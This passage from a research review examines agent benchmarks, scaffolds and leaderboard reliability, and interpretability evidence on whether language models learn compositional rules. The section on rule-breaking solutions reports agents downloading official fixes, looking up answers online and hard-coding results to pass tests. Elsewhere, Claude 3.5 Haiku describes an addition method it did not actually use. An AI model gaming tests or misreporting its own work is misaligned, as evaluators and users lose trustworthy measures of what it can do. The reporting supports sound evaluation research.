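The choice of scaffold matters more when some scaffolds are built for the benchmark. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs. A purpose-built scaffold beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On a set of website tasks, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another, so the choice of scaffold could affect which company's model looked best.

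Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used later data from the same leaderboard, together with 13 other benchmarks, to estimate how far such rankings can be trusted. Their measure of reliability for a ranking of models is

$$\frac{M}{M + \frac{T}{t} + \frac{S}{s} + \frac{E}{ts}}$$

Here $M$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $T$ and $S$ measure how much a model's advantage varies with the task and with the scaffold, and $E$ is the remaining noise. The evaluation uses $t$ tasks and $s$ scaffolds. Adding tasks reduces every source of error except the one that depends on scaffolds. If $S$ is half of $M$ and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't rise above 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, however many tasks there are.

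Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models inside them. Leaderboards are therefore a good guide to which system to use, but a much poorer guide to which model is better at composing. These figures are compatible with Liu and Han's results, because a purpose-built scaffold and a general one differ more than two finished coding products do. The estimates for single benchmarks are uncertain because most of the nine benchmarks in the leaderboard had only two scaffolds.

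### Training on short tasks, testing on long ones

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied whether a harness can help a model generalise beyond its training. They used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They trained the model both on its own, with the whole document in its prompt, and inside several harnesses, including an RLM.

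The model without a harness often scored higher on the short training tasks, but it improved less on the long ones. The RLM improved more slowly in training, and its scores on the long tasks stayed close to its scores on the short ones.

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a good harness keeps a task "locally in-distribution". The whole task may be unlike anything in training, but each call to the model gets an input of a familiar kind. In the customer-message example, a file of a million messages needs more calls than a file of 10,000, but each call still reads 100 messages. The main model can also reuse the same program.

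The other harnesses help show which features matter. One could run code but not call the model on pieces of text. It did well on tasks that an ordinary program could solve, such as following links through a graph, but struggled on tasks that required judging the meaning of many separate items. The RLM did best on those tasks. With Pi, which resembles ordinary coding agents and can use sub-agents, the model learned methods such as reading fixed parts of a file or writing out long lists by hand. Like the four-digit substitute for long multiplication, these methods worked on short problems but failed on long ones.

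The evidence for this explanation has two problems. First, on the task with the 64-fold increase, the test documents contained 2 to 4 million tokens, but the model was built to read about 262,000 at once. Its failure there without a harness is therefore weak evidence about composition, though most of the other tasks don't have this problem. Second, Zhang and colleagues call an input familiar if the model can handle it reliably, without checking whether similar inputs were in its training data. This makes it nearly circular to say that the harness succeeds because its calls are familiar. The finding that the main model reuses similar programs on longer tasks is better evidence, though Pi's results show that similar steps don't guarantee success.

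#### Transfer to harder tasks

The benefits of training on short tasks were smaller when Zhang and colleagues tested the models on eight more difficult benchmarks with long inputs, whose tasks did not break down in the same ways as the training tasks. The average scores were:

| Setup | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model without a harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
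| RLM, trained on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM, trained on invented tasks designed for these benchmarks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM, trained on worked solutions to such tasks | not tested | 58.5 |

For the stronger model, most of the gain in the third row came from the harness, and training on the short tasks added only 2.4 points. The result in the last row depended heavily on help from Claude Opus 5.5, which studied separate examples from each benchmark, worked out a program that could solve them, and invented tasks that the same kind of program would solve. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on solutions produced with those programs as hints, and called the resulting model RLM-27B.

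### Whether the studies conflict

METR found that elaborate scaffolds made no clear difference, while Zhang and colleagues found that a harness made a large one. Differences in setup explain most of this disagreement. METR's baseline, ReAct, already lets a model use tools and work in steps, whereas the weakest setup in Zhang and colleagues' study was a model that had to answer from a single huge prompt. METR also used much stronger models and did no training, and its software tasks rarely require an agent to judge thousands of separate items.

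Scaffolds seem to matter most when a model runs into a limit that the scaffold can remove. Liu and Han's clearest exception probably involved a limit on response length. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, deliberately gave an agent room for only 20,480 tokens of text. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169 when the harness shortened old tool results as the space filled up and intervened when the agent stalled or repeated itself. The same changes helped three other models.

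If this explanation is right, the advantage of an RLM should shrink as models get better at using long inputs. The Qwen results don't show this yet, since the newer model gained more from the harness than the older one did. The newer model may have been better at writing the code that the harness requires.

### Whether the model or the harness does the composing

In the million-step Tower of Hanoi experiment, the program that divided up the work did most of the composing. An RLM leaves more of the composing to the model, because the harness provides a Python session and a way to make further calls, and the model decides how to divide the task and combine the results.

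The results in the table support giving the model some of the credit. Qwen3-30B did worse in the untrained RLM than with no harness at all, so the harness alone did not give it the ability to divide up tasks. The model improved after training that changed only its parameters. In this sense it learned to compose, although it needs the harness to use what it learned.

The programs that the model writes are also relevant to the rule reading of "solved". A program that splits a file, labels every piece and adds up the results contains an explicit combining rule, and anyone can check that the rule doesn't change with the file's length. The labels still come from a neural network, which can make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues call these systems neurosymbolic, as Marcus calls Claude Code, although a neural network wrote the symbolic part.

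But the model learned a fairly narrow skill. It could reuse a way of dividing up a task on longer examples and on different subject matter. For example, it applied a ranking method learned on writing styles to mathematics problems. It did much worse when the new task needed a different method, so these results are closer to reusing a known method than to inventing one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RLM-27B could combine whole solutions. They took 87 tasks that the model solved 97.5% of the time and chained them in groups of four, so that it had to solve each task to receive the next. If the tasks were independent, the model should have completed about 90% of the chains (0.975⁴), and somewhat more because it had two attempts at each task, but it completed only 55.2%. They had chosen the tasks partly because the model did well on them, so 97.5% may overstate its usual success rate,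 but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The researchers then trained the model to solve one task and hand the rest of the chain to a fresh copy of the whole system. This raised the success rate to 77.5%. Hinting that the model should do this, without this training, lowered the rate to 47.2%. The harness already allowed these handoffs, but the model needed training to use them well.

### Budgets and number of attempts

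An agent that runs out of tokens fails even if it could have finished the task. In its February comparison, METR first gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per task. Its success in Claude Code still seemed to be rising near that limit, so METR tried 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. Kapoor and colleagues also found little consistent benefit from more computation. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave the same or lower accuracy.

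Scaffolds with similar scores can differ widely in token use and cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found that scaffolds running the same model differed by 0 to 8 points in score, but by up to a factor of 40 in tokens per solved task. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in accuracy. If one agent gets ten times the budget of another, a comparison of their scores partly reflects that difference.

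The number of attempts affects the result even more. An agent that succeeds half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Success within three attempts shows that the agent can produce a correct composition, but its average success rate is a closer measure of reliability. A user benefits from several attempts only with some way to recognise a correct one.

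Scaffolds can affect an agent's best and average scores differently. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models in different scaffolds on long AI research tasks. For each model, the best score in three attempts varied by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. The average of the three attempts varied a little more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi-K2.7-Code. The scaffold mainly affected how consistent the agents were and did not change the models' ranking.

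### Automatic scoring and human review

SWE-bench gives a model a project's code and a description of a problem, then tests the model's changes. The project's maintainers might still reject changes that pass the tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

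Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also had them review changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this correction, the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic scoring. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

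Only some of these rejections are evidence of a failure to compose. The clearest cases are changes that solved the problem but broke other code in the project, since the parts then don't work together. Other changes passed the tests without properly solving the problem, which is a weakness of the tests as much as of the model. Others had poor style or didn't follow the project's conventions.

The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on what models can do, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. The models are now more than a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed. METR found weak evidence that human approval was rising more slowly than test scores.

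### Memorised and faulty benchmark items

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports serious flaws in many of the benchmark's problems, although software engineers had checked each one for soundness. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%.

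Many of the flawed tests checked for details that the problem description didn't mention. One required a function to be called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used another name would fail. A model can't infer an arbitrary name from the parts of the problem, so failing such a test is no evidence that it can't compose.

Passing a test that requires something the task description doesn't ask for can be evidence of memorisation. One such test required a parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. OpenAI checked three models for memorisation, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench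 Pro instead.

The replacement soon had similar problems. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least 10 points of the 80.3% come from broken tasks, because the sound tasks make up only 70% of the benchmark. Some of these points may come from tests that accept incomplete solutions.

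Tests that reject correct solutions lower a model's score, while lenient tests and memorised answers raise it. You can't assume these errors cancel out, and correcting a score for both requires knowing which tasks the model passed.

#### Solutions that break the rules

An agent can also pass a test without solving the problem. Liu and Han found that in early runs with internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up benchmark answers online and others that hard-coded plausible results to pass the tests.

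A scaffold can leak test items to the agent. One scaffold for a customer-service benchmark included them among the examples in its prompt, which Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after they had paid for the runs. A copied solution, even a correct one, is not evidence that the agent can construct one itself. Final scores alone would not have exposed the leak, so evaluators need to read the records of what agents did. METR uses a language model to flag suspicious runs, which people then review.

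### METR's re-estimated horizons

In January 2026, METR expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved its evaluations to different software. It then measured 14 models again. The new 50% horizons included:

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (late 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
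| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old estimates and 59 times on the new ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, and METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs.

METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was longer with the new software (164 minutes versus 122), but its task scores did not differ significantly. On the new tasks, the three models METR tested with both versions had nearly the same horizons with each. The software had some effect, but the choice of tasks probably mattered more.

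If adding some tasks and removing others changes GPT-5's horizon by half, the horizon partly reflects the choice of tasks, which limits what it can establish about composition. Both versions of the suite still show that horizons have been growing quickly.

### What a report has to state

*Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, wants every submission to name the model and the exact versions of the harness, the test environment and the dataset. Someone trying to interpret the score as evidence of compositional skill also needs to know:

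- The limits on tokens, time and steps, and whether the agent could use the internet.
- The number of attempts at each task, and whether the score is an average or the best result.
- Who or what judged the answers, and how the evaluators dealt with faulty tasks and rule-breaking.
- How much the score changes when the same system runs again.
- How the same model does in a simpler scaffold, and how another model does in the same one.

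The number of tasks matters too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one scaffold setting reduced GPT-4o's score from 10 to 6 out of 15 customer-service tasks, but with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. Liu and Han calculate that even a 45-task test would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that accounting carefully for uncertainty leaves close comparisons undecided more often than it reverses them.

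One of Liu and Han's results is an example of more complete reporting. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 in version 2.1.280 of Claude Code, with high reasoning effort and no internet access, on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model made one attempt at each task per run and passed 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs. It passed 37 and 38 in single runs in the two other scaffolds. This is good evidence that the scaffold made little difference to this model on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that the model can solve new problems, because the tasks are public and outsiders can't check whether its training data contained the solutions.

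## What has been found inside the networks

A score shows only which answers a system gave, so it can't settle whether the system has learned the rule or a substitute for it. Researchers who looked inside networks in the past two years have found working parts of rules, often alongside shortcuts. They have also found a network that contains a good map of its world but still makes mistakes navigating it.

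### How to look for a rule

As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Probing tests whether these numbers contain a particular piece of information. Researchers record the activations for many inputs and train a simple classifier to predict from them, for example, which state a city is in. If the classifier is right about cities it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to extract.

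A classifier may be able to recover information from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. Changing the information might then leave the network's output the same. The classifier may also have learned part of the task itself from the labelled examples.

In an intervention, researchers change some of a network's activations and let it finish its calculation. If replacing the activity for "Texas" with the activity for "California" changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento, the replaced activity must have helped to produce the answer. Only intervention supports a causal claim like this, because it changes the suspected cause while the input stays the same. Interventions need a control, since a random change of the same size might also disturb the answer. An edit can also put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce.

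Behavioural tests of consistency check whether a model's answers to related questions could all come from one rule, and they don't require access to the network. If the answers couldn't, something went wrong, but the test doesn't show where.

### Tracing a two-step inference

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

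Single units in a language model usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the network, made up of 30 million "features". Each feature is rarely active and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also used some shortcut reasoning alongside this chain.

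The researchers tested the trace by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that lead it to say a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't have produced.

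In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, each thought had its own node, so there were no parts to swap. Haiku's processing of this question had a part for the state, and swapping it changed the answer as the rule predicts. However, this result shows only that such a mechanism exists in at least one case. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present successes. Such a mechanism also doesn't guarantee reliable answers, as the low scores on Redwood Research's two-step questions suggest.

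### Arithmetic with reusable parts

The same researchers traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorised table of single-digit sums to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is a correct method but not the one the network had used.

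Haiku's method works as long as the rough estimate is within 5 of the true sum. If it is further off, the nearest number with the right last digit is wrong by ten or more. Six-digit sums would need a far more precise estimate, while carrying works the same way at any length. So the method looks good for short numbers but may not extend to long ones.

However, its parts are surprisingly reusable. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes ended at minute 45. It was active again in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

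Haiku can also use a sum as a step in a longer calculation. When the model is given (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards outputting "9", but other features indicate that the calculation is unfinished. The 9 feeds into the multiplication, and the model outputs 27. This is composition in a fairly literal sense, although the trace covers only one small expression.

#### Composition learned from examples in the prompt

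Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, investigated what leads a network to compose in the first place. They trained small Transformers, with eight layers, to calculate

$$b^{a^x} \bmod 59$$

which means raising $a$ to the power $x$, raising $b$ to the power of the result, and keeping the remainder after division by 59. If $a$ is 2, $b$ is 10 and $x$ is 3, the first step gives 8, and 10⁸ leaves a remainder of 15.

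The networks had to infer $a$ and $b$ from examples in the prompt. In one version, a prompt contained ten examples of powers of $a$, ten of powers of $b$ and then four of the combined calculation. The test used pairs of $a$ and $b$ that had never occurred together in training. These networks could solve combined problems before seeing any combined examples in the prompt. They also made fewer errors than networks trained on the same kinds of problem in separate prompts.

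Probes could extract the intermediate result (the 8 in the example) from the networks that had seen the parts and the combination together, most clearly in layers 5 and 6, but largely couldn't from the comparison networks. The researchers then gave examples of one pair of numbers followed by combined problems that used a different pair. The networks failed, as you would expect if they were building their answers from the parts.

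Networks trained on prompts with only four examples of each part and sixteen of the combination did improve slightly on the mismatched problems as they saw more of them, so they must have been learning some of the combined function directly. Lee and colleagues conclude that networks use the compositional strategy to different degrees, depending on their training prompts. Because the mismatch test changes the prompt and not the activations, it shows that the answers depend on the examples of the parts, but not that they depend on the number the probe extracted.

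### The street map that seemed incoherent

Some of the best-known evidence against internal rules comes from taxi routes. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes Transformers that learned to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its starting point, destination and earlier turns. The most accurate network chose legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map that researchers reconstructed from the networks' outputs looked little like Manhattan's. Forcing the taxi away from its destination on three quarters of its moves also made the routes much worse. Two routes that end at the same corner and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, but the networks often treated them differently.

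Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the most accurate network, which had been trained on random walks. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, when the taxi was there. They then edited the activations to change the taxi's encoded location to another intersection that was also one move from the destination, but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network made the right move for the new location. It did so in 8% of cases when the edit used a random intersection instead, and never without an edit.

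The network represented streets as well as intersections. When the researchers inserted an intersection and then gave the network a legal move, the correct next intersection gained the most activity for 76.6% of streets. A separate mechanism tracked the direction of the destination. With it disabled, the taxi still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant places.

So the network had a good map and used it, but its representation of its current location was sometimes wrong. It represents 4,516 intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. On long rides, the pattern for the current intersection can weaken until the pattern for another is stronger, and the network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. The failure is partly one of length generalisation, because training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the test that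 produced the strange map.

When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the network's signal for the correct position, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so errors in tracking position don't explain all of the network's failures on detours.

The consistency test was especially misleading. Of 146 pairs of routes, 94 failed the test, although the network had placed both routes in every pair at the correct shared corner. The later parts of the rides caused the failures.

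The original conclusion is much better supported for networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. The same kind of probe reliably identified only 12.7% and 17.1% of their intersections, and they almost never completed a detour. Random walks are more varied than efficient taxi routes, which fits the earlier finding that a network learns parts best when they appear in many combinations.

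### Planets, forces and the choice of rule

Keyon Vafa, who led the street-map study, tested another group of networks a year later. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law, by which the force between a planet and its sun is

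$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

The researchers trained the network further on a small sample of correct forces and tested whether it could predict the rest. A network that already worked with forces should have done this well, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19$m_1$)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

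When a network's activations fit several descriptions of the world, a probe can't show which one the network relies on. Testing the network on a new task gives some indication, but this is still a test of behaviour, and the street-map case is a reason for caution in using such tests to draw conclusions about a network's internals.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals. The network started with unrelated codes for neighbouring intervals and never learned an accurate map of space from them. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. Probes could then extract the shape of a planet's elliptical orbit from the network almost perfectly. When the network's input was limited to the last two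 positions, probes could extract the force almost perfectly too.

This evidence comes from probes alone, so it doesn't show that the networks used either quantity. The researchers also chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need only two. Still, the result complicates the question of whether a network has "the rule", because more than one rule can predict orbits. Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them, and his description is a real rule for predicting them. The networks with the longer history, whose activations fitted Kepler's description, also predicted positions more accurately than those whose activations fitted Newton's force. A network can therefore have a good rule for its training task without having the more general one that a physicist would want.

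AI systems investigating altered laws of physics can also predict well without identifying the law, or the reverse, according to *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026). In five trials with an altered drag law, all the predictions passed, but only one system identified the correct exponent. In five trials with an altered law of gravity, four systems identified the exponent, but only one predicted well over a long period. Both samples are tiny and come from an unfinished experiment.

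### Models that can state a rule but not apply it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand ideas in a limited number of predictable ways. If a person can define a haiku, for example, we assume that they can also recognise one. The same exam may not work for a model that misunderstands things differently, because the model could pass without understanding the concept. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

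"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model still got about 28% of yes-or-no questions about examples wrong, and it failed 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a poem that didn't follow it, and then correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

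In another test, models judged examples they had written themselves. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, compared with 1.5% for o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning. But when models graded answers to questions they had made up, o3-mini contradicted itself more often than GPT-4o (33% against 23%).

Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't test people. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well disagree with an expert about whether a Reddit post commits it. Some of the failures probably come from the ordinary difficulty of applying a definition. All the models tested are also now old.

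#### Working out who someone is

Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, did test people. They described six people and their relationships, then asked about phrases such as "Amber's parent's friend". In one task, the answer was the formula friend(parent(amber)). In the other, it was the person the phrase refers to, found by looking up Amber's parent and then that parent's friend.

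| | Writing the formula | Naming the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five language models | 95.0% | 79.8% |
| 32 people | 71.1% | 82.8% |

The people answered only questions with two relationships, while the models' questions had up to five, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But the pattern also appeared in a comparison limited to two-relationship questions. The models did worst, at 66.1%, when they had to name the person and arbitrary letters stood for the names and relationships.

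The formula often just rearranges the words, so a model can write it without working out who anyone is. The models' higher score on that task is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Naming the person is a better test, and the score of 79.8% is far above what guessing among six people would give, which suggests the models could compose, though not reliably. In the one direct comparison between a standard model and a version trained to reason in writing, reasoning clearly narrowed the gap between the two tasks. Evelo and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness isn't built into the architecture.

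### When the activations and the answers disagree

In the adjective-noun study, the activations looked better than the answers. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested twelve models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on three tasks:

- Whether a sentence stays true without its adjective. Someone who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief.
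- Whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal.
- Whether a compound names a kind of the thing it mentions. A trenchcoat is a coat, and a turncoat isn't.

Larger models and models trained to follow instructions often did worse. On the first task, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 78.0 out of 100 before instruction training and 18.0 after. Yet the information needed for the answers could be recovered from the activations at above-chance levels across models and layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models represent compositional structure but don't consistently turn it into correct answers.

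Some of these results may have a simpler explanation. Three different models scored exactly 78.49 on the first task, and five scored exactly 33.33 on the second. On a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of each answer, this scoring method gives 33.33 to a model that always chooses the same answer. Several models were probably answering without regard to the question, so their low scores are weak evidence about whether they can compose.

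The probes don't show that it can, either. The researchers trained the probes on labelled examples, so the probes may have learned some of the task themselves. Dhar and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link between the activations and the answers. The obvious next step would be to edit the activations, as in the street-map study.

### Asking models to write the rule

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, avoid the question of what is new to a model by showing it every example. They ask it to write the rule as a program. In their task, a string of four letters determines a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter has two possible values and controls four cells, so there are 16 strings.

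The score depends on how many letters and cells the program has to mention. A program with a separate rule for each letter value needs 8 rules, each linking one letter to four cells, for a total size of 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that simply lists every case has a size of 16 × (4 + 16) = 320, and each wrong answer adds another 20. If the total is $L$, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{320 - L}{280}$$

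with a minimum of 0. The average scores depended heavily on which cells each letter controlled:

| Cells controlled by each letter | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A row | 95.7 | 92.9 | 84.7 | 0 |
| A 2 × 2 block | 57.1 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 0 |
| A column | 27.3 | 30.4 | 14.7 | 0 |
| Four random cells | 0.7 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 0 |

The rule is equally compositional in every row of the table, and a learner can always find it by comparing strings that differ in one letter. The models did well mainly when the cells were next to each other in the text. The four models that received the random rule in words turned it into a correct program at least 98% of the time, so the models didn't lack the programming skill.

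With random cells, o3-mini wrote out the lookup table, so its programs made almost no mistakes but had an average size of 318. Since the 16 examples cover every case, this is a reasonable response, and the score partly measures whether a model looks for a shorter program. These models are also much less capable than current ones.

Xu and colleagues also gave some models 8 of the 16 examples and asked for the grids of other strings. Qwen-Max got all of these right when letters controlled rows, although its programs for the same task scored only 46.7. Across models, accuracy on the grids and program scores weren't significantly correlated. The rule a model writes is therefore uncertain evidence of how it gets its answers, as Haiku's account of its own addition had suggested.

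### How much a mechanism would prove

Many of these networks are small and learned a single task. Frontier models have far more varied training, which could make reusable parts more useful, so the failures of a network trained only on orbits may not carry over to them. The successes may not carry over either. Haiku was a commercial product, but it dates from 2024, and tracing explains its choice of one word at a time. Current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Part of the rule they follow may be in that text, and activations from a single step wouldn't reveal it.

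Finding shortcuts alongside a rule doesn't show that a model lacks the rule. People also memorize that 6 plus 9 is 15 and use this when they carry. *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2019) argues that compositionality is "predominant and approximate, not universal or absolute". If that is true of human language, a network that mixes rules with shortcuts may be closer to people than a pure symbol system would be. It then matters less whether the network has shortcuts than whether it follows the rule when a shortcut would give a wrong answer. The California experiment is encouraging because the model answered Sacramento after the state was edited, even though the prompt still said Dallas.

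A clear mechanism doesn't guarantee good performance either. Beckmann and colleagues compared their large street-map network with a narrower one that had also trained on random walks. In the intervention test, edits worked more than half the time for 94.0% of intersections in the large network and 88.5% in the narrow one. But the narrow network lost its place about a third as often and completed 77.5% of detours, compared with 63.1% for the large one.
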